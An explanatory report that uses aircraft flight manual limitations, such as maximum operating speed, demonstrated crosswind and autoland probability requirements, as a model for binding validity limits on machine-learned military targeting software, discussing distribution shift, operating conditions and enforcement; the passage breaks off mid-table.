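# Aircraft flight manual limitations as a model for limits on learned targeting models

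## What a flight manual limitation is and why a targeting model might need one

The maximum operating speed of an airliner is the highest speed at which its crew may deliberately fly it. It is given as an airspeed in knots (VMO), which applies at lower altitudes, and as a Mach number, or fraction of the speed of sound (MMO), which applies higher up. For one airliner type, which flies with Rolls-Royce RB211-535 or Pratt & Whitney PW2037 and PW2040 engines, a data sheet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives 350 knots or Mach 0.86. This speed is an operating limitation, meaning a condition or value in the approved part of an aircraft's flight manual that the crew must by law observe. People who write rules for military AI could use similar limitations for targeting models, the machine-learned software that picks out possible targets for a weapon, though whether they would work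 for them is an open question.

The manufacturer works out the speed during certification, when an aviation authority determines from evidence that a design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer bases the speed on the structure's design speeds and on flight tests, and leaves a margin below the fastest speed it has shown to be safe. The US rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* define the limit in nearly identical words. A crew may not deliberately exceed it in climb, cruise or descent unless authorized to do so for flight testing or pilot training. A captain who exceeds it to make up time has therefore broken the limitation, unlike one whose aircraft a gust carries past it.

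Pilots read the speed limit off the airspeed indicator, and exceeding it slightly does not wreck the aircraft. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the shock waves that form near the speed of sound develop gradually. A pilot who exceeds the limit by a few hundredths of a Mach number keeps full control but reduces, at least a little, the margin within which the aircraft handles predictably. At higher speeds, the shock waves can move the centre of lift and make the control surfaces unreliable. The usual response, according to the pilots' reference site Code7700, is to follow the aircraft's manuals, which will probably call for pulling the throttles back and extending the speed brakes. Section 91.9 of the US aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, also forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying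 with the limitations in its approved flight manual.

### What the flight manual contains

A flight manual is the approved document that states an aircraft type's limitations, procedures and performance. Its name in American rules is the Airplane Flight Manual, or AFM. *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), an FAA advisory circular, recommends a layout for it. Manufacturers may follow the circular or use another method that satisfies the regulations.

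The limitations section covers weights, centre of gravity, fuel, engines, airspeeds, manoeuvring loads, permitted kinds of operation, minimum crew, and restrictions on particular systems. The FAA wants these limitations written in mandatory language. It also asks manufacturers to list the extremes of altitude, temperature and similar variables for which they have shown compliance with the rules. A limitation therefore marks how far the evidence extends, and conditions may not become dangerous until well beyond that point.

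Procedures come next, with step-by-step instructions for normal flying, failures and emergencies. Some carry a "warning", which means that someone may be hurt or killed if the crew ignores it, and some a "caution", which means that equipment may be damaged. The performance section then gives figures such as the runway length the aircraft needs and the speeds at which it stalls. Some of its charts count as limitations, so a limitation can be a curve as well as a single number. For example, the maximum take-off weight for a short runway on a hot day may be on a chart in the performance section, with a reference in the limitations section that makes it binding.

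A flight manual can contain both approved and unapproved material. EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* requires manufacturers to separate the two and identify them clearly, and the American rule is the same. The FAA's circular gives two examples of information that the rules do not require. Stopping distances with automatic brakes go with the other approved material if the FAA has approved the figures. Take-off performance on a slush-covered runway is unapproved, but a manufacturer may still print it in a different section, labelled as guidance only. Pilots then get the best available estimate and can see that no authority has approved it.

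Each approved page of a flight manual shows a notation of approval, a date or revision number, the aircraft model and a document number. According to the FAA's handbook for pilots, the manual's contents apply to a particular make and model, usually down to the serial number.

Airline pilots seldom use the flight manual in flight. It was once often their only manual, and it included checklists for use in the cockpit. As aircraft grew more complicated, manufacturers began to write a separate flightcrew operating manual describing the aircraft and its systems, and the flight manual of many airliners became a shorter reference document. The FAA now advises manufacturers to keep it to the smallest practicable amount of material. An airline may also have its own manual. Under the US rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, a crew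 may carry a manual of the kind the airline regulations provide for instead of the flight manual. The crew must still follow the limitations in the approved flight manual. Aviation therefore separates a short legal document from the longer manuals that crews work from, and anyone drafting limits for a weapon would have to decide whether one document could serve both purposes.

### What a targeting model is

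A targeting model is machine-learned software that detects, classifies or selects objects as possible targets for a weapon. It learns what a tank looks like from labelled examples, not from a programmer's description. Developers collect images (or radar returns, or infrared frames), and people mark the objects in each one and attach labels such as tank, truck or bus. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, often many millions, that convert an image's pixels into a score for each label. During training, a program runs the labelled images through the model, measures how far the scores are from the human labels, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers freeze the numbers, run the model on labelled images they kept out of training, and count the mistakes.

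The software can miss a tank that is there or report a tank where there is a bus. Developers can make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common by changing the score above which the software reports a target. A single "error rate" is therefore always incomplete, and a careful test report gives a rate for each.

Both error rates vary with the conditions in which the software is used, unlike an aircraft's wingspan, which is fixed. A model learns whatever patterns separated the labels in its training images. Some of those patterns belong to the object, and others belong to the scene around it, such as the colour of the soil or the length of the shadows. If the scene changes, some of the patterns that the model's scores depended on disappear. Distance has a more direct effect, since a vehicle four times as far away covers about a sixteenth as many pixels. Range, viewing angle, snow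 and concealment are all operating conditions, a term for any feature of the sensor, the target or the surroundings that affects a model's error rate.

The arithmetic is short. If a share *p* of the images comes from each condition, and the model has error rate *e* in that condition, then the overall error rate is the weighted sum

*E* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ

In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 images of vehicles, 900 on bare ground and 100 in snow. The model gets 2% of the bare-ground images wrong (18 mistakes) and 30% of the snow images wrong (30 mistakes), so the report gives an overall error rate of 4.8%. The army then uses the weapon in the north in winter, where four in five vehicles stand in snow. The error rate there is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%, about five times the reported figure, even though the software has not changed.

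This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. The invented case is easier to handle because the testers had some snow images, so anyone with their breakdown could have redone the calculation before the move. If they had tested only on bare ground, the report would give 2%, and there would be no figure for snow to put into the formula. The weapon's crew might not notice anything odd either, because the software returns scores in the same format for any image, and the scores can be high when they are wrong. A classification score has no equivalent of the red line on an airspeed indicator unless somebody builds one.

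### The proposal

This report examines a proposal to turn a targeting model's test results into a short list of binding limits that accompanies the weapon, much as certification does with an aircraft's test results. Each entry would be a validity limit, a stated boundary on operating conditions outside which no one may rely on the model's tested performance. A hypothetical entry might read, "Do not use automatic vehicle classification at ranges above 1,500 metres, or where snow covers the ground." Like a flight manual, the list would apply to one identified version of one system.

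Inside a validity limit, a model will still make mistakes at about the rate the testers measured. Outside it, the model may work perfectly well, but nobody has shown that it does. The limit also doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful or how much a human must decide. Pentagon policy addresses human judgment separately. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Bloomberg News report that NDTV carried in June 2026. A commander exercising that judgment would still want to know whether the 4.8% figure applies to the terrain where the weapon will be used.

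The question has some urgency because, according to the same report, the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision in April 2026 of the doctrine US forces use to choose targets. The revised text describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the passage describes an expected change, not current practice. If forces do make that change, they lose a check that no limits document provides, a person who looks at the scene before anything starts and may notice that it is unlike anything in the tests.

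### Three claims inside the proposal

The proposal depends on three claims, and any one of them could fail while the other two hold.

One is that testers can find such limits. Speed limits are relatively easy to find because speed is a single number and, as the Mach example shows, problems build up gradually. The task is harder when a speed limit depends on weight, loading, altitude or Mach number, because EASA then requires the manufacturer to establish a limit for each critical combination. That is workable with four well-understood factors, but a targeting model may be sensitive to many more, including some its developers have not thought of. Ten operating conditions with four levels each make 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and no physical law implies that a model that does well at two neighbouring points also does well between them. Testers might need to test far fewer combinations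 if most turn out not to matter, but they would have to show that.

Operators must also be able to tell, at the time, whether they are within a limit. The FAA asks for speed limits in the same terms and units as the cockpit instruments. When it requires crews to switch on engine ice protection in icing conditions, it defines those conditions as a temperature of 10°C or below together with visible moisture, such as cloud, rain, snow, or fog that cuts visibility to a mile or less. A pilot can check both by reading a thermometer and looking outside. American regulators also replaced two speed limits, a normal operating limit and a higher never-exceed speed, with a single limit at the lower value, at a time when they worried that traffic and other duties were drawing pilots' attention away from the airspeed indicator. Operators of a targeting model could check some of its operating conditions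 as easily, since they can see snow and read a range off a sensor. But a limit such as "do not use against vehicles under camouflage netting" would require them to know about vehicles that the netting is meant to hide.

The remaining claim is that someone can enforce the limits, and this is where the contrast with aviation is clearest. A pilot who ignores VMO breaks a federal regulation. The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021 and encourage real-time monitoring, do not have the force of regulation. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, which surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets on the battlefield. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the principles as a memo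 and "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor their systems after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the proportions should not carry much weight. The three "don't know" answers are still a problem for the proposal, because if nobody monitors a system in service, nobody will find out that a unit has used it outside its limits.

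## Choosing the conditions to limit

Anyone who drafts limits must first decide which conditions to limit. For airliners, the law largely determines those conditions. Section 25.1583 of the US aviation regulations, in the FAA text of 2014, lists the limitations that a flight manual must contain, and companion sections tell the manufacturer how to establish each one. The headings in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Limitations and Information*, as of July 2026, cover the same topics.

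| Category | What the manual gives | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Maximum operating speed, manoeuvring speed, highest speeds with flaps or landing gear out | Numbers |
| Weight and loading | Weight limits, and how far forward or back the centre of gravity may lie | Numbers and charts |
| Powerplant | Thrust, rotation speed, gas temperature, time at take-off power, type of fuel | Numbers and a named fuel |
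| Crew | Smallest permitted crew and its functions | A number and a list |
| Kinds of operation | Night flying, instrument flying, icing, long flights over water | Yes or no |
| Altitude and temperature | The extremes of each | Numbers |
| Load factors | The g-forces in manoeuvres for which the manufacturer has proven the structure | Numbers |
| Systems | Restrictions on equipment such as the autopilot or anti-skid brakes | Mostly yes or no |

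Section 25.1583 has no paragraph on systems. The FAA circular on flight manuals takes that category from two more general sections. The circular's examples include the flight management system, along with the software's identifier if the system can display it.

Every entry is either a measurable quantity or a condition that is met or not. Some entries are derived from something vaguer, such as crew workload, which no instrument on the aircraft measures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014) has manufacturers consider workload, how easily each person can reach the controls, and the kind of flying, and then set a minimum number of crew. An airline can check that number before departure.

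The FAA's *Powerplant limitations* (2011) also exempts some engine quantities from needing a limit if the design of the installation prevents the crew from exceeding them in normal operation. The same reasoning could shorten the list of limits for a targeting model. For example, if the software is built not to classify anything beyond 1,500 metres, the operator doesn't have to remember a maximum range.

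### Where weather limits come from

Pilots have two sets of weather limits, but only one is in the flight manual, and it depends on the aircraft. The FAA circular normally restricts take-offs and landings to tailwinds of 10 knots or less. Under the circular, the manual should also list any engine limits in heavy rain, hail or turbulence.

Weather minima, the lowest visibility and cloud height in which a crew may take off or land, come from operating rules and the airline's own approval. Under the FAA's *Takeoff and landing weather minimums*, an airline pilot may not begin a take-off on instruments if the reported weather is below the minima in the general rules or in the airline's operations specifications, the document in which the FAA sets out what that airline may do. The minima also depend on the captain's experience, so they are not limits of the aircraft itself. One rule in the Code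 of Federal Regulations raises the landing minima by 100 feet and half a mile for a captain of a turbine-powered aircraft who has not yet served 100 hours in command of the type, and the airline rule, in the Code's *Landing weather minimums*, uses the same 100-hour threshold.

Landing in very poor visibility requires both kinds of permission, one for the aircraft and one for the airline. Regulators sort such landings into Categories I, II and III, with III the most demanding, and the flight manual gives the aircraft's approval status for each. The airline must then obtain its own authorization, and the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) describes how. Authorization for Categories II and III is given in paragraph C060 of the airline's operations specifications, according to the FAA's *Removal of All Foreign Procedures and Foreign Airports* (2025).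 An airline without that paragraph may not fly these approaches, even if its aircraft is capable of them. The 2018 circular also separates aircraft capability from operational approval for tailwinds. Where a manufacturer has shown that an aircraft can cope with more than 10 knots, the circular's suggested wording states that the finding "does not constitute operational approval".

Drafters of limits for a targeting model would also need to separate the software's technical limits from each force's rules for using it. "Tested to 1,500 metres" describes the software and should be passed on to every unit that uses it, while "Only operators with 20 hours on the system" is one force's policy. If both are in one list, each policy change means revising the technical document, and an operator who wants an exception can't tell whether the limit came from a trial or from a headquarters.

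### Operating conditions for a targeting model

Researchers in automatic target recognition use a working classification that groups operating conditions under sensor, target and environment. No regulation lists the categories for a targeting model. Sensor conditions include range, resolution and viewing angle. Target conditions include the vehicle's type and variant, the direction of its turret and any netting over it. Environmental conditions include ground, vegetation, weather, light and nearby objects.

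The grouping is useful to a drafter because operators know very different amounts about each group. They usually know most about their own sensor and least about the target, whose crew may be trying to conceal it. Civil aviation has no real counterpart to the target group, because nobody deliberately conceals conditions such as weather. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and other engineers from organizations including Thales, Airbus and NASA's Ames Research Center, sorts the parameters for machine learning in aircraft into environmental, operational and system-health groups.

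Researchers also distinguish standard from extended operating conditions. This distinction became common through MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), an American military research programme of the 1990s that collected radar images of military vehicles. In the usual standard test, the software trains on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and then has to recognise the same types of vehicle from 15 degrees. In extended conditions, the test images differ more from the training images. They may show a vehicle from a much steeper angle, a different variant of the same tank, a turned turret or a partly hidden vehicle. Errors are generally more common in these conditions.

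"Standard" here means close to the training data, which is not what a soldier would mean by it. A tank with its turret turned to one side is common on a battlefield, but it is an extended condition for software trained only on tanks with their guns forward. A drafter who reads "tested under standard conditions" should therefore ask what the training set contained.

### The operational design domain

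Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles call the full set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work its operational design domain. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, reproduces the definition for road vehicles from SAE, an engineering standards body. That definition includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. But usage varies. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collected six definitions, one of which covers everything a vehicle can meet on the road, while another covers only the conditions in which it can operate safely. Listing a condition under the latter definition therefore implies that the vehicle can operate safely in it.

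EASA applies the term to what it calls a machine-learning constituent, the part of an aircraft system that contains machine learning. Kaakai and colleagues describe a constituent as one or more trained models together with the software or hardware that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The constituent has a domain, and each model inside it has its own domain, which may be smaller.

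Their worked example starts from a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an aircraft must function. They hand the take-off part of the envelope to a machine-learned constituent, with the domain

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

In the example, the designers have too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train a model, so they start the model's domain at 0 feet. The constituent must still handle lower airfields, which it can do by switching to another function. The upper speed limit of Mach 0.4 is too low, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed it during take-off. If nobody has thought of these aircraft, the designers find out in service that the domain should have reached Mach 0.5. One corner of the region, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, needs no testing because no runway is that high.

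The most troublesome point in the example, at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, is well inside the domain, yet the model gives the response that would suit Mach 0.225. The designers defined the domain by altitude and speed and left out air temperature, which changes the speed of sound and therefore the Mach number. The figures are only illustrative, since at a constant true airspeed the air would have to be about 200°C warmer to shift the Mach number that far, but the mechanism is real. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty", meaning data that is inside the domain as the designers defined it but would be outside if they had included one more parameter.

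A targeting model's operational design domain records the conditions its developers meant it to handle, while its validity limits mark how far the tests went. A drafter who copies the domain into the limits is treating the developers' intentions as test evidence.

### Four tests for a limiting variable

A targeting model may have dozens of operating conditions, most of which would make poor limits. A good one meets four criteria. It must affect the error rate, because otherwise the limit would restrict the user without reducing errors. The operator must be able to observe it during use. Testers must be able to vary it in trials to find where the limit should be set. A drafter must be able to state it in one line that two operators would read the same way. For aircraft, airspeed meets all four criteria. Of five candidates for a targeting model, slant range also meets all four, as does one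 of the two angles that make up viewing angle. The rest fail at least one criterion or meet them only with qualifications.

| Candidate | Changes the error rate | Operator can observe it | Testers can vary it | Fits in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viewing angle (depression) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viewing angle (aspect) | Yes | Only after finding the vehicle | Yes | Yes |
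| Snow cover | Very likely | Usually | In the right place and season | With a definition |
| Partial concealment | Yes | Not for vehicles the software misses | Yes | Yes |
| "Unfamiliar vehicle type" | Yes | No | Only for types they can obtain | No |

**Slant range** is the straight-line distance from sensor to target. A laser rangefinder measures it, and testers can vary it by moving the sensor. It is a proxy for the number of pixels the vehicle covers, which also depends on the lens. Osborne and Hawkins advise engineers to monitor the variable that directly causes the harm. Rain, for example, can make a robot unsafe by obscuring its sensor or making the floor slippery. Devices can reliably detect an obscured sensor or a loss of friction, but nobody can yet reliably forecast rain for an exact spot. That reasoning favours a limit in pixels over one in metres, but the software can count a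 vehicle's pixels only after finding the vehicle, so a pixel limit can't cover vehicles the software misses. A limit in metres, for a stated lens setting, covers both detected and missed vehicles.

**Viewing angle** consists of two angles. The depression angle is how steeply the sensor looks down. Over level ground, its sine is the sensor's height above the target divided by the slant range, so a drone 500 metres up and 1,500 metres away looks down at about 19 degrees. The drone has both numbers before it finds anything. The aspect angle describes which side of the vehicle faces the sensor, and it is unknown until the vehicle is found. Testers can avoid an aspect limit by testing vehicles from all sides and basing the other limits on the side that gives the worst results.

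Snow cover can serve as a limit if somebody defines it. "Snow" might mean an unbroken white field or a few patches under a hedge, and two operators could reasonably disagree about which counts. Aviation solved the same problem with icing conditions by defining the term. Snow may also matter only in combination with something else, such as a daylight camera. Osborne and Hawkins found such a combination in their analysis of a delivery robot, which could become unsafe at 11 lux or less if the surrounding lights and its infrared camera had also failed. A drafter could name the sensor in the snow limit in the same way, though the line would be longer.

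Operators could not always apply a limit on **partial concealment**, although the condition suits trials because testers can park a tank behind a wall and measure how much of it shows. An operator who sees half a vehicle behind a barn can decline to trust the software's label, but can't apply the limit to a vehicle that nobody has found. A limit on camouflage netting has the same flaw. A drafter could instead limit use by visible surroundings, such as "do not use in woodland or among buildings". An operator could obey that blunter limit, but it would forbid many uses that were fine.

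**"Unfamiliar vehicle type"** is the worst of the five limits, even though it is easy to write down. To apply it, the operator would have to know which types were in the training data and then identify the vehicle, which is the software's job. The software can't be relied on to flag an unfamiliar type either, because many classifiers have to choose among the labels they were given. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) shows a widely used image detector labelling street art on a building as a bus. Testers should try the software on vehicles kept out of training, but results for five unfamiliar vehicles don't establish an error rate for a sixth. The nearest workable limit is a list of the types tested, with a rule that commanders use the software only where intelligence gives them good reason to expect those types and no others. Intelligence can be wrong,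 so the uncertainty remains, but it moves to people who may be better placed to judge it.

### Can the list ever be complete?

All this assumes that somebody has thought of the right candidate conditions. Safety engineers at the University of York have given two reasons to doubt that anyone has.

The first problem is that the world contains too many conditions to list. Osborne and Hawkins write that completely defining the context of safe operation for a system in a complex open environment "could be an intractable task". An analyst who tried would list every object the system might meet, then break each one down by size, colour, texture and clothing, and most of that detail would not affect safety. Hawkins describes a published list from the US road safety agency, which drew on more than 50 sources, and another that covers cloud cover in detail, but notes that none comes with a guarantee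 of completeness. The remedy in both works is to start with a coarse description and add detail where analysis shows that it affects safety.

A good reply to this objection is that a limit need only name the conditions that were tested, as flight manual limits already do. The FAA circular has manufacturers give the runway surface as "smooth and hard-surfaced, or any other type approved". Nobody has to list gravel, sand, mud and wet grass, because any surface without approval is outside the limit. Similarly, the normal limit on slope is 2 percent up or down, and steeper slopes are allowed only if the manufacturer validates the effects. The hypothetical entry earlier in this report instead forbade use "where snow covers the ground". Like any prohibition, it allows whatever it doesn't mention, so the operator could use the software over a flooded field that no tester ever saw. A better entry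 would be "Use only over bare soil or short grass".

The second reason is harder to answer. Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in human terms, such as fog, rain and road layout, while a trained model works on arrays of numbers, and that the two need not match. Fog may impair a driver more than the software, and something no driver would notice may impair the software more. They cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They think adding more human categories covers a few of the gaps at best and can create false confidence. They would instead probe the model itself to find where it works, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

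Limits that name only what was tested can still leave out a condition that matters, because someone has to choose which conditions to record. If no tester recorded the height of the sun, the entry for bare soil will cover bare soil at any hour, and the operator will be within every written limit at dusk, when shadows are long. A flight manual that left out air temperature would have the same gap. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may not catch such cases, since designers who knew to look for the condition would have included it in the domain.

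A drafter can reduce the risk by recording where and when the trials took place and limiting use to similar regions and months. An operator can check this limit with a map and a calendar, and it would also cover features of those places that nobody thought to write down. The drawback is that software whose only trials were in the Arizona desert in June would be outside its limits in most of the places where an army might want to use it.

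## How test results become a limit for an aircraft

Once a manufacturer knows which conditions to limit, it has to set a value for each one, and what that value means depends on how the manufacturer arrived at it. An airliner's maximum operating speed, crosswind figure and wind limits for automatic landing are all given to pilots in knots, but they have different bases. The maximum operating speed is well below the fastest speed at which test pilots have flown the aircraft safely. The crosswind figure may be only the strongest crosswind that occurred during testing. The wind limits for automatic landing mark the conditions in which a simulator produced very few bad landings.

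### Maximum operating speed

To derive the maximum operating speed, engineers start from two speeds they choose before the aircraft has flown. Design cruise speed (VC, or MC as a Mach number) is the fastest speed at which the structure must withstand the strongest gusts in the rules. Design dive speed (VD or MD) is higher, and the aircraft must stay intact and controllable up to it. The maximum operating speed may not be above VC, so most of the work is deciding how far VD must be above VC.

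eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* allows two ways to set the gap between design cruising speed (VC) and design dive speed (VD). The simpler way is to keep VC at or below 80% of VD. A manufacturer that wants a smaller gap must calculate how much speed the aircraft could accidentally gain in an upset and in bad weather, then use the larger result.

In the upset, an aircraft flying steadily at VC is tipped onto a path 7.5 degrees below its original one. It stays on that path for 20 seconds with the power still on, and then the crew pulls up at 1.5 g, half a g more than in level flight. From the start of the pull-up, the manufacturer may assume that the crew reduces power and extends the speed brakes. On the downward path, gravity accelerates the aircraft by *g* × sin 7.5°, or about 2.5 knots per second. Over 20 seconds this adds roughly 50 knots, less the speed lost to rising drag. The manufacturer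 may calculate the speed gain instead of flying the manoeuvre, provided its aerodynamic data are reliable or conservative.

The weather calculation covers horizontal gusts and flight into jet streams and cold fronts, and allows for instrument errors and differences between airframes. At altitudes where Mach number sets the limit, the gap must be at least Mach 0.07. A manufacturer can justify a smaller gap with an analysis that includes the effects of automatic systems, but it can never be less than Mach 0.05. In practice, the upset usually determines VD and the gusts usually determine MD, according to the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), a report by specialists from manufacturers and aviation authorities.

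Section 25.1505, which Code7700 quotes, connects these design speeds to VMO, the limit in the flight manual. VMO must be far enough below the dive speed to make it "highly improbable" that a crew will inadvertently exceed the dive speed. The rule gives no numerical probability for that phrase. It requires the gap between VMO and the dive speed to be at least as large as the one already calculated between VC and VD, or larger if flight tests show that the aircraft needs more.

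The EASA (2025) data sheet for the Airbus A320 gives a VMO of 350 knots and an MMO of Mach 0.82 but does not list dive speeds (VD and MD) among its airspeed limits. Pilots in an online forum thread, *High Speed Protection in A320*, quote dive speeds of 381 knots and Mach 0.89 from Airbus. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the rule of thumb in *Control your speed… in cruise*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, which puts MD at MMO plus 0.07 and VD at about VMO plus 35 knots.

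| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 767-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum operating speed | 350 knots / Mach 0.82 | 360 knots / Mach 0.86 |
| Design dive speed | 381 knots / Mach 0.89 | 420 knots / Mach 0.91 |
| Gap | 31 knots / Mach 0.07 | 60 knots / Mach 0.05 |

If the A320's VC equals its VMO, the simple 80% method would have put its dive speed nearly 90 knots above VMO. Air pressure on the structure grows with the square of speed, so the airframe would have had to withstand about 30% more pressure. Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023) attributes the smaller gap to the automatic overspeed protection on the company's aircraft, and explains that a lower dive speed means lower loads and a lighter structure. The 767's Mach gap is the smallest the present rule allows.

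The *Code of Federal Regulations* defines a speed, VFC, up to which the aircraft must meet a set of stability and control requirements. VFC must normally be at least midway between VMO and the dive speed demonstrated in flight. The 767's VFC is 390 knots, halfway between its VMO of 360 and its demonstrated dive speed of 420. Above VFC, the pilots must still be able to recover, but the handling may be worse.

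The main danger near the dive speed is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air. When a wing bends and twists slightly, its lift changes, and above a certain speed the changing lift adds energy faster than the structure can absorb it. Flutter can destroy a wing or tail within seconds, so section 25.629 of the US rules requires the design to be free of it up to 15% above the dive speed, or about 438 knots for the A320.

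Test pilots don't fly that fast. Engineers shake the aircraft on the ground to find its natural vibrations and use the results to calculate what will happen at higher speeds. Pilots then fly up to the demonstrated dive speed (VDF) in small steps. At each step they disturb the structure, and engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. The pilots don't go on to the next step if the damping has dropped sharply. For the final 15%, beyond VDF, engineers rely on calculation, supported by the damping trend they measured up to that speed.

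Members of the advisory committee's working group disagreed about what else the gap should cover. The manufacturers wanted to leave instrument errors and production differences out of the calculations. They argued that the upset is already more severe than real pilots' reactions would produce, and that no aircraft in service had shown a lack of structural strength, even after large overspeeds. The authorities' structures experts replied that without those allowances the result might not be "reliable or conservative", which the rule requires. The group proposed to ignore an airspeed installation error of less than 3 knots and to count a larger one in full. It wrote no guidance on production differences, partly because manufacturers set the structural speeds before they have an aircraft to measure. The service record gives the manufacturers' argument only limited support because, by their own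 account, gusts as strong as those in the calculation are very rare. Few aircraft have met one, let alone while their airspeed system was reading badly.

### Crosswind

A crosswind pushes a landing aircraft sideways, and the pilot has to line it up with the runway just before touchdown without letting a wing drop. Section 25.237 requires the manufacturer to establish a crosswind speed at which it has shown that the aircraft can take off and land safely on a dry runway. That speed must be at least 20 knots, or a fifth of the aircraft's stalling speed in the landing configuration if that is higher, but it need not exceed 25 knots. For an airliner that stalls at 110 knots in that configuration, the manufacturer must therefore demonstrate at least 22 knots.

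Most manufacturers would like to demonstrate a higher crosswind, but they depend on the weather. Test teams watch the forecasts and fly to windy places (Keflavik in Iceland is a favourite), and they may still not find the wind they want. Suppose the strongest steady crosswind they met was 33 knots. If the pilots needed all the rudder to land in it, 33 knots is the most the aircraft can handle. If they had plenty of rudder left, the tests haven't shown the most it can handle, because the wind was never strong enough.

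These two results go into the flight manual differently. If the value is limiting for take-off or landing, the FAA requires it in the limitations section, where it binds the crew. If it isn't limiting, the manufacturer may print it elsewhere in the manual as a demonstrated value, the most severe condition that testers flew. EASA's guidance is the same. One aircraft can have both kinds of value, because a crosswind may be limiting for automatic landing but not for manual landing.

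FlyByWire's *Aircraft Limitations*, written for users of a simulated A320, lists a "maximum certified crosswind for takeoff" of 35 knots and, on the next line, a "maximum demonstrated crosswind for landing" of 38 knots. Both figures include gusts and appear in a list of limitations, so a reader could easily mistake the demonstrated 38 knots for a limit as binding as the certified 35.

A pilot who treats a demonstrated value as a legal maximum will sometimes divert when the aircraft could have landed safely. Diverting takes extra fuel and time, but the airline may still prefer it, and can make the demonstrated value binding on its own crews. It is more dangerous to assume, because the figure "isn't a limit", that the aircraft can handle somewhat more wind, when nobody has tested that.

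In March 2008, an Airbus A320 landing in a storm at Hamburg touched the runway with its left wingtip. Its manual gave a maximum demonstrated crosswind of 33 knots, gusting to 38, and the tower had reported gusts of up to 47 knots. Germany's accident investigators thought it would have been reasonable to abandon the approach. The contributing factors they listed included the lack of a definition of "maximum crosswind demonstrated for landing" in the manuals and a misleading description of the term.

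A range limit for a targeting model could be ambiguous in the same way. "Tested to 1,500 metres" might mean that errors rose steeply beyond that distance, or that the test site was 1,500 metres long.

### Automatic landing

In thick fog, an airliner's autopilot can follow radio beams down to the runway, raise the nose and touch down by itself. The crew may see the runway too late to correct a bad landing, so regulators want to know beforehand how often the system will make one.

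FAA Advisory Circular 120-28D, issued in 1999, defined a bad landing partly by where the aircraft touches down. It set a maximum probability of one in a million for each of three outcomes: touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, touching down more than 2,700 feet past it, and landing with the outboard wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline. On a runway 150 feet wide, wheels 70 feet from the centreline are 5 feet from the edge.

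Testers can't show such a low probability by flying. If the true probability of a bad landing is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* landings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, they would need that chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is exactly one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000,000

A team making 20 landings a day would need about 400 years, without a single bad landing in all that time.

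Manufacturers therefore simulate the landings. Engineers program a model of the aircraft, its autopilot and the radio beams, and the computer simulates thousands of landings or more. For each landing, it draws a new combination of wind, turbulence, weight, centre of gravity and beam error from distributions that represent what the aircraft will meet in service. The engineers record where each landing ends and fit a curve to the scatter, which gives them the probability of the rare landings outside the box. Test pilots also make far fewer real landings, and the engineers check that these scatter as the simulator predicted.

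The European specifications for all-weather operations, CS-AWO, require two calculations from such simulations. In the average case, every condition varies as it would in service, and the probability of landing beyond any one side of the box may not exceed one in a million. In the limit case, the engineers hold one condition, such as crosswind, at its worst permitted value and let the others vary. The probability may then be as high as one in 100,000. Without the limit case, many good landings in calm air could offset poor ones in strong winds.

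An invented example shows how a wind limit comes out of this. Suppose that an aircraft's outboard wheels are 15 feet from its own centreline, so that it can land 55 feet off centre before they pass the 70-foot mark. Its touchdowns scatter in a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 10 feet, and each knot of steady crosswind moves the average touchdown 0.6 feet to one side. In a crosswind of *w* knots, the probability of passing the mark is

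*P*(*w*) = Φ(−(55 − 0.6*w*)/10) + Φ(−(55 + 0.6*w*)/10)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Crosswind | Average distance off centre | Chance of passing the 70-foot mark |
|---|---|---|
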